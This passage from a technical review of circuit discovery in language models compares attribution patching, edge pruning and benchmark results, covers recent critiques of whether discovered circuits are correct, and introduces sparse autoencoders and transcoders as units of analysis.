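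They tested the circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 Small, measuring faithfulness on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its performance on clean ones. They wanted circuits that had only 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On naming the country for a capital city, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size. On making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads that EAP selected had no selected inputs, so they received only corrupted information and had to be discarded. EAP also scored the crucial edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. On the indirect object task, with logit difference as the metric, both methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching quickly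 passed 0.8.

The improvement is less straightforward than the tanh example suggests. EAP-IG's scores correlated with exact patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, better than EAP's, but their total error was not consistently smaller. Blending the embeddings changes every activation at once, whereas an exact patch changes one edge and leaves the others as they were in the clean run, so adding steps doesn't make the score converge to the patching effect. EAP-IG's ranking agreed with exact patching more closely than EAP's did over roughly the top 50 edges, but not generally beyond them.

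EAP-IG has two common variations. One blends each layer's activations instead of the embeddings, which multiplies the computation by the number of layers. The other, EAP-GP, replaces the straight line with a path that follows the model's gradients to avoid regions where they are nearly zero. It takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

### Sensitivity to activations

The quantity behind these scores is a derivative with respect to an activation, on chosen inputs, with the weights fixed. Write M(x, a, w) for the score on prompt x when a component's activation is a and the network's weights are w. EAP computes

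(a' − a) · ∂M/∂a

at the clean activation and averages it over pairs of prompts. The derivative measures how steeply the score responds to the activation, and a' − a says how far and in which direction the corrupted prompt moves it. EAP-IG averages the derivative over several blended inputs, but the weights are the same in all of them.

A connection can therefore score zero because the score doesn't respond to changes in it or, as with patching, because it carries the same value on both prompts. A different pair of prompts would give different scores in the same model.

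Training also uses backward passes, but it goes on to compute the derivative with respect to the weights w and then changes them. EAP computes derivatives only with respect to activations, so unlike a susceptibility, it doesn't measure the response to a shift in the training data.

### Keeping token positions apart

An edge in most of these graphs stands for a connection at every position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding an edge's scores across positions can distort the ranking. If an edge scores 100 at one token and −100 at another, the scores add up to zero and the edge looks irrelevant. An edge with a small effect at every token can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token.

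They measured both effects for GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task. Adding up signed rather than absolute scores across positions changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, while repeating one method on different subsets of the data changed only 3.9%. Ranking each edge by its largest effect at any position, instead of its total effect, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), gives each component a separate node at each position. It must therefore also score the connections between positions, which run through attention. To score the key that a head uses from one earlier token, PEAP recomputes the head's output with only that key corrupted, then multiplies the change by the gradient at the head's output. The recomputation includes the softmax, so the linear approximation begins only after the head. On the year-completion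 task, the resulting circuits were as faithful as position-blind ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges, counting an edge once for each position where it appears.

Results for separate positions are hard to combine across prompts of different lengths, so Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another, for example, are both labelled as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the circuits found with its labels were about as faithful as those found with human labels.

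### Learning a mask

EAP and its variants score each edge as if the rest of the network were intact, but a circuit has to work with nearly everything else removed. Bhaskar and colleagues' method, edge pruning, searches for a whole set of edges at once. It freezes the model's weights and gives each edge a mask value m_uv between 0 and 1, which mixes the clean and corrupted signals:

input to v = Σ_u [ m_uv z_u + (1 − m_uv) z'_u ]

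A mask value of 1 keeps the edge and 0 replaces it with its corrupted value. Gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimise the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, plus a penalty that pushes the proportion of removed edges towards a target. To stop the mask from settling at intermediate values such as 0.4, the method draws each value from a random distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then clips it to that range, so that many values are exactly 0 or 1. After training, the edges with mask values above a cutoff, such as 0.5, form the circuit.

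Edge pruning is closely related to EAP. The derivative of a loss with respect to m_uv is (z_u − z'_u) · ∂loss/∂h_v. When all the mask values are 1, this is EAP's estimate for that loss with the sign reversed. Unlike EAP, edge pruning recomputes the derivative thousands of times as other edges disappear. This helps when two heads are redundant, since methods that score edges separately may discard both. Mask training can also weaken both at first, but the loss rises when neither is left, and training then restores one of them. The resulting circuit is faithful but still omits the other head. Makou and colleagues found that even repeated runs of ACDC return different circuits that work equally well.

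Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on a version of the indirect object task with 30 sentence templates. Each circuit kept about 3.4% of GPT-2 Small's edges.

| Method | Time, 200 prompts | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 prompts | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

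Only edge pruning did better than guessing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge pruning's running time barely grew because the number of training steps was fixed. At its best, it found a circuit that was as faithful as one from ACDC and had 2.65 times fewer edges. On a simpler version of the task with a single template, the methods were much closer when the circuits kept more of the edges. Like ACDC, edge pruning recovered both compiled circuits exactly, using zeros as replacement values.

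EAP did poorly here, although Syed and colleagues found it better than ACDC with a different measure. They counted how many edges matched a published circuit, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues ran the circuit EAP found and compared its predictions with the model's. A circuit can contain most of the expected edges and still fail because it lacks one essential connection, as happened with the first MLP layer.

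The largest model in the edge pruning study was CodeLlama-13B, which evaluated expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave instructions, the full model was right 82% of the time, and a circuit with 1,041 of its 3.87 million edges was right 79% of the time. When the prompt gave worked examples instead, the model scored 89% and a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt. The search required 32 H100 GPUs, partly because edge pruning stores every component's output separately instead of adding it to a shared stream. Even a circuit of about 1,000 edges is hard to interpret, and the researchers analysed only a small region of it by hand.

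### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Each of these papers used its own tasks and measures. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and tests each model only on the tasks it can do.

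Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards. The benchmark patches every edge outside the circuit with its value on a contrasting prompt and computes

f = (circuit's score − fully patched model's score) / (full model's score − fully patched model's score)

so 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model. Plotting f against the proportion of edges kept gives a curve, from which Mueller and colleagues compute two numbers. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better. They differ when a circuit outperforms the model, for instance by leaving out heads that lower the right answer. If f were 1.4 for all circuits with less than half of the edges and 1 for the rest, CPR would be 1.2, which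 looks excellent, and CMD would be 0.2, which counts the excess as an error. CMD is therefore the better measure of whether a circuit explains what the model does.

EAP-IG had the best average on both measures in the original comparison. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results since then, from a competition later in 2025. One team's sequential version used EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, and its hybrid version averaged the result with the scores of three EAP variants. Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, since such edges help on some prompts and hurt on others. It then chose among the remaining edges with an optimisation algorithm instead of a greedy search.

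The table gives CMD followed by CPR for the three combinations of task and model on which the first team submitted results.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 |
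| EAP-IG, then edge pruning | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
| Hybrid average | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Edges with stable signs | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The hybrid has the highest CPR in all three columns, and filtering by sign has the lowest CMD in two. But the hybrid has no results on the larger models, and on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 8B, filtering by sign does worse than EAP-IG, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

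Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG try to approximate, does surprisingly badly on Qwen. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. But it also tests edges one at a time, so even perfect scores for individual edges can produce a poor circuit. Exact patching also did badly on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. There they measured how often each method ranked an edge in the circuit above one outside it, where chance is 0.5. Exact patching scored 0.28, compared with 0.73 for EAP and 0.81 for the version of EAP-IG that blends activations.

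The small CMD values make the methods look better at finding small circuits than they are. CMD is an area measured along the proportion of edges kept, and circuits with more than a tenth of the edges make up 90% of that range. Hanna and colleagues wanted to find circuits with up to 1% of the edges, but a method that failed completely at those sizes would add only 0.01 or 0.02 to its CMD. This may partly explain why EAP scores well on GPT-2 Small here but so badly in Bhaskar and colleagues' test.

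ACDC and plain EAP are now mainly baselines, and EAP-IG remains the usual starting point in 2026. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library of 13 discovery algorithms with EAP-IG as the recommended default. Seth and colleagues argue that data is often the main obstacle for new tasks, because gradient methods need a well-matched corrupted version of every prompt. CircuitKIT can generate these from templates. It also includes two methods that need only clean prompts. One learns a mask, and the other splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both through the network.

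The choice of replacement values affects both which circuits are found and how methods compare. When Mueller and colleagues computed EAP's scores for GPT-2 Small with averages instead of contrasting prompts, its CMD on the indirect object task rose from 0.03 to 0.29. They expected a gap because the benchmark evaluates circuits with contrasting prompts. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the ablation used for evaluation can reverse the ranking of two methods.

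## When a circuit counts as correct

A faithful circuit reproduces a model's behaviour, but researchers usually want to conclude something stronger, that the circuit is how the model does the task. That conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The model handles every input in the task by one mechanism.
2. Circuits with different edges are different mechanisms.
3. A circuit that matches the model on average explains its behaviour in general, including its mistakes.
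4. The method would find nothing in a network that has nothing to find, and would not find several incompatible explanations in one that does.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested all four, and none of them holds in general.

### One task, several mechanisms

The standard workflow returns one circuit per dataset. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao tested what happens when a dataset is built to involve two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to name what box D contains. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1 8B and kept the top 5% of edges.

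| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is mostly two circuits joined together, which cannot be inferred from its faithfulness.

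Few researchers would mix these tasks by accident, but the same problem can arise within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four standard tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. A circuit failed to transfer if, on the other variant, it was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

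The seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. All nine pairs of sequence-completion variants transferred both ways, so some tasks may well have a single mechanism.

The proposed remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits. For each prompt, the method scores every edge with EAP-IG and records the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. It compresses each record to 20 numbers, clusters the prompts and finds a circuit for each cluster. On mixtures of tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 Small, the clusters' circuits generally worked on their own task and failed on the other, whereas circuits from randomly chosen groups of prompts worked on both.

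Results within a single task were less clear. On the seven pairs that failed in both directions, 87–100% of prompts were in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. For four of the seven, the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them, while random groups showed a boundary in two. On the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters themselves, because the automatic rule produced too many. They therefore treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

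### Different circuits, one computation

Circuits with different edges do not necessarily use different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues tested this connection on a copying task whose rule is the same whichever tokens it uses. The model sees five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the tokens from four bands, based on how often tokens appear in the training data, and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

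Circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the models process rare words with special circuitry.

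To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers took the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuit and added them to the edges common to all five. They then measured how much accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

Transfer efficiency is 1 when edges help every condition equally and 0 when they help only their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own condition and by 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency was 0.81, in the 70-million-parameter model, which was poor at the task anyway. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

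The supposedly specialised edges were also unstable, with about nine in ten appearing in only one of the three runs. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions gave nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy in the four larger models. In another test, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the same four models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from one band.

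A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on the edges' own condition remained in every model. It disappeared under zero ablation, but this also pushed the three largest models close to zero accuracy, which left little room for a difference. Weak specialisation is therefore still possible. The study didn't examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

Keeping every outgoing edge of the selected components could hide the variation between runs, because the extra connections can make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

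A test that finds no specialisation is convincing only if it can detect specialisation where it exists. Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. Seven learned both rules, and in six of these, ablation confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. In those six, circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeat runs on the same rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06.

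These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Changing how common the tokens are doesn't alter the rule for finding the answer, but asking about the eighth item instead of the first might change how the model looks it up. Edge overlap alone would not distinguish the two cases. The pairs that failed to transfer in both directions still had a median overlap of 45%, higher than the overlap between repeat runs on the same band in the largest Pythia model. The comparison is rough because the models and circuit sizes differ, but it suggests that running each circuit on the other's inputs is a much better test than comparing edges.

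### Circuits and the model's mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on right and wrong answers separately. On the indirect object task, GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each circuit chose the same name as the model.

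| Circuit | Model right, mean ablation | Model wrong, mean ablation | Model right, resampling | Model wrong, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-found, 26 heads | 99.5 | 15.2 | 91.2 | 40.6 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 97.3 | 11.8 | 91.5 | 24.8 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 99.1 | 41.7 | 97.8 | 51.4 |
| Edge pruning, about 260 edges | 98.3 | 11.4 | 93.7 | 17.6 |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce the model's mistake gives the right answer. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit correctly answers most of the prompts that the model gets wrong, so it describes the model poorly on those prompts. Overall agreement would still be about 98.8%, because the mistakes are rare. The three automated methods all searched for circuits that match the model's whole output distribution, so a focus on right answers doesn't explain the problem.

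The rarity of mistakes can't be the whole explanation either. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the discovery examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search on the indirect object task, agreement on mistakes rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

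Another possible explanation is that models make mistakes mostly on close calls, where a small error in the circuit is enough to flip the answer. This explains some of the results. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges matched 80.0% of the model's right answers on the hard science questions and 54.9% of its mistakes. But it matched only 46.7% of the right answers where the model's preference was as narrow as on its mistakes. On the indirect object task, however, every circuit still matched right answers more often than wrong ones after the same adjustment for narrow preferences. One exception to the overall pattern is an EAP-IG circuit for the Docstring task, which matched 69.4% of wrong answers and 65.6% of right ones.

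To find out what the hand-found circuit lacked, the researchers searched for attention heads to add at particular token positions. They chose 63 additions and tested them on 26,000 new prompts. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's 225 mistakes, and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on its right answers. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3% agreement on the mistakes. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name reached 20.4%, so the chosen additions did more than make the circuit err more often.

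The added heads mostly worked through heads already in the circuit. In one test, the researchers altered the information these heads read from the object of the sentence, as if "gave a bone to" had been "gave a snack to". This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had newly reproduced a mistake. Holding the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed undid 68 of these corrections. The object therefore affects how strongly the circuit avoids the repeated name, which the original account doesn't mention.

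The larger circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes but 106 fewer right answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000, so an average score would hardly have shown this improvement.

### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain regions that responded to the emotions in the pictures, because it made thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar cases from neural networks, such as apparently interpretable features found in transformers with random weights.

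The paper proposes running the same method on B randomised copies of the network and comparing the scores:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 randomised copies does as well as the trained network, p is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for sentiment did better than guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies. Random layers pass on much of the information in the input words, so a probe can succeed even when the layers have learned nothing. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.

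These results don't carry over directly to circuits, because a circuit has to reproduce behaviour, while a probe only has to find information. Conmy and colleagues ran an early check of this kind on the induction task. Every method they tried found circuits that matched trained networks significantly more closely than control networks, so the methods detect something that training produced. But this check can't show whether a different circuit would also work.

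### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subgraph as its own network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

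Starting from candidate algorithms did not single out one explanation of a network that computes XOR. A search for places in the network that matched the intermediate steps of either of two algorithms found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm. In a perfect match, changing an intermediate value in the network has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. These networks are tiny and their tasks are artificial, and large language models may behave differently. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

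*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how this happens and what can be done about it. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The table shows which circuits match the network's output in three tests when nodes outside the circuit are set to zero.

| Circuit | Normal inputs | A forced to 1 while X is 0 | B forced to 1 while X is 0 |
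|---|---|---|---|
| A only | correct | correct | wrong |
| B only | correct | wrong | correct |
| A and B | correct | correct | correct |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful on normal inputs. Choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B, which no general preference for simplicity can break because the two nodes are interchangeable. The forced values do single out the circuit with both nodes, but in a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidates.

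The paper therefore proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. They would report the uncertainty of any result, and if several explanations did equally well, they would report all of them. Researchers could still choose questions that suit a favoured explanation, but readers would be able to see that choice. Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Finding out which algorithm the model runs requires evidence that rules out all but one.

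*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applies this view to EAP and its variants. An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt, even when researchers compute it exactly instead of estimating it with gradients. When they average importance over a limited dataset and then apply a cutoff, small fluctuations produce different circuits. The exact calculations cover only two tasks in GPT-2 Small, and the study counts every edge equally, so it could miss a stable core of edges among others that vary. The edges shared by most of Makou and colleagues' circuits closely resemble such a core.

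### Controls and planted circuits

These findings are a stronger reason to doubt a single untested circuit than to doubt circuit discovery itself. Several of these studies include checks, some more demanding than others, that could address the objection.

Comparing a circuit with random ones takes little computation. Each of Makou and colleagues' 75 copying circuits outperformed 100 random sets with the same number of edges. This rules out that any subgraph of that size would do, but the test is weak because many different circuits could pass it. Randomised networks provide a harder test, and researchers can also reset a single block to see whether it contributes anything.

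Held-out prompts are useful only if they differ from the discovery prompts in a relevant way. The Qwen circuit for the first item in a list passed its held-out test, with a faithfulness of 0.93, because those prompts also asked about the first item. It is more informative to change the syntax or the number of items, or to test separately on prompts the model gets wrong.

Agreement between methods is harder to judge. Makou and colleagues repeated their main comparison with EAP-IG, whose circuits had an edge overlap of only 28–60% with ACDC's. With both methods, circuits had no substantial advantage on their own frequency band, so the conclusion held even though the edges differed. CircuitKIT makes such comparisons easier by evaluating its algorithms with a common set of six diagnostics and matched baselines. But different methods can fail in the same way. Under mean ablation, all four circuits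 in the table of mistakes failed to reproduce most of the mistakes.

Planted circuits are the most direct check because researchers know the answer in advance, as with the compiled transformers whose circuits ACDC and edge pruning recovered. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used planted circuits to test the faithfulness score itself. They took ten small transformers trained to contain known circuits and made same-sized altered versions of each circuit by swapping edges. They then ranked these circuits by KL divergence from the model's predictions and by how often each circuit gave the model's answer on held-out prompts, and compared the two rankings.

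With resampled activations, the KL score ranked the circuit that matched fewer answers higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs of altered circuits, depending on the task. With zeros, the figure reached 70% on two tasks. On one of these, the score with zeros also ranked the planted circuit below an altered one in 72% of comparisons, and the altered circuits ranked above it matched 61 percentage points fewer answers on average. Among circuits that four discovery methods had found for published tasks in pretrained models, the score with resampling ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2–24.4% of pairs.

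In that last result, the preferred circuits matched only one or two percentage points fewer answers on average, and the test used just 100 prompts per task. The second ranking also came from circuits running on resampled activations, so it doesn't directly measure how the intact model works. The score seems unreliable mainly for choosing between circuits of nearly equal quality, whereas ablation with zeros can produce serious errors.

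Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the replacement values, which give the circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. They selected 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside each circuit. This corrected 96 of the rankings, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 combinations per pair, which made success more likely, but each correction also had to work on held-out prompts.

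Most planted circuits are in small or specially built models, which may be easier to analyse than a real one. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants them in ordinary pretrained models through adapters, small trainable modules added to the network. During training, labelled examples of a chosen behaviour can change only a reserved set of units in each adapter, while all other examples can change every unit. The researchers then ablate the reserved set on held-out prompts to confirm that the behaviour depends on it. They know the circuit lies inside the set, but not which units carry out the behaviour. The set may also contain units that suppress the behaviour, so keeping the whole set doesn't always preserve it. The test can therefore show that a method has chosen units outside the reserved set, but not whether it has chosen the right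 units within it.

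## Feature dictionaries and neurons as the units of a circuit

Most of the circuits described so far use attention heads and MLP layers as nodes. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* notes that each of these can do several jobs at once, so a circuit built from them can't isolate one behaviour. An MLP layer in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons. If a circuit for completing "The parents" with "are" includes that layer, it shows that something in the layer matters, but not whether the layer detects plural nouns, favours plural verbs or does both. The same layer would probably also appear in circuits for addition and for naming capital cities. Researchers have therefore tried smaller units, mainly learned features and individual neurons.

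### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* contrasts polysemantic neurons, such as an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars, with monosemantic neurons, which fire strongly for only one feature.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it.

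Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how superposition works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of the active features. A feature's readout is the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, or zero if the dot product is negative.

| Active features | Activation | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
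|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone reads at its true strength. When two are active, they interfere, and each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, which looks the same as none being active. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions, and any two of them interfere much less.

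If the two coordinates are neurons, both are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Two features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are perpendicular, so they don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Rotating the axes would be enough to separate these features.

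### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, it should be possible to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a list of feature strengths f_i and then rebuilds x from the list. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread defines the two steps as

f_i = ReLU(w_enc,i · x + b_i)

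x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i w_dec,i

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The encoder vector w_enc,i detects feature i, and the decoder vector w_dec,i is its direction. There are usually several times as many features as x has dimensions. In the simplest version, with every decoder vector held at length 1, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The trained SAE supplies a feature dictionary, and researchers interpret each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found interpretable features, which showed that the method works beyond small models.

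The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature activations. Take the three directions above as decoder vectors, with λ = 0.2. When only feature 1 is active, setting f₁ = 1 reconstructs x exactly and gives a loss of 0.2. Setting f₁ = 0.9 gives a lower loss, 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so training pushes f₁ slightly too low and leaves some reconstruction error.

When features 1 and 2 are active together, the dictionary minimizes its loss by setting both activations to 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.36. A fourth decoder vector pointing at (0.5, 0.87) would lower the loss to 0.19. If the two features often occur together, an SAE with spare capacity will therefore tend to learn the combination as a separate feature.

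*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two related faults of real dictionaries. In feature splitting, one broad feature breaks into several narrow ones. In feature absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a broad one's cases. For example, a feature for plural nouns might fail to fire on "parents" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word.

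### Transcoders

An SAE describes activations at one place in the network, but a circuit also has to describe how features at one place produce features at the next. Suppose one SAE describes the input of an MLP layer and another describes its output. An input feature can affect an output feature only through the layer's neurons, and each neuron's response to that feature depends on which other features are active. The strength of the connection between the two features therefore changes from prompt to prompt.

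A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer instead of describing its output. It has the same form as an SAE, but x is now the MLP layer's input and the target is the layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

Each feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder vector and writes to it along its decoder vector, and the only nonlinear step is the feature's own ReLU. The direct connection from feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is then a single number, the same on every prompt:

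w_enc,j · w_dec,i

If w_dec,i is (2, 1) and w_enc,j is (0.5, 1), their dot product is 2, so a strength of 3 in feature i adds 6 to the input of feature j. This dot product is called a virtual weight. It covers only the direct route through the stream. Routes through attention also depend on where each head attends, and in most models a normalisation step rescales the stream before each layer.

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The transcoder is trained to match the MLP outputs of all layers jointly. A property that the model maintains across ten layers may then need one feature instead of ten near-copies, which makes circuits shorter. The drawback is size, since a 32-layer model needs 528 decoder matrices instead of 32.

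Neither kind of transcoder replaces attention. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) extends the idea to GPT-2's attention layers, with separate dictionaries for queries, keys and values. The query and key dictionaries typically have 10 to 20 features active per token. An attention score becomes a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature, plus constant terms, so a researcher can see which pair made a head attend to a token. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a similar replacement for Qwen3-1.7B that researchers can explore online.

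Virtual weights don't give a circuit on their own, because many of them are side effects of superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, August 2026) demonstrated this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits gave about 331 million virtual weights. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output token increased the logit of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. All these connections share a residual stream of only 256 dimensions, so unrelated tokens and features inevitably overlap.

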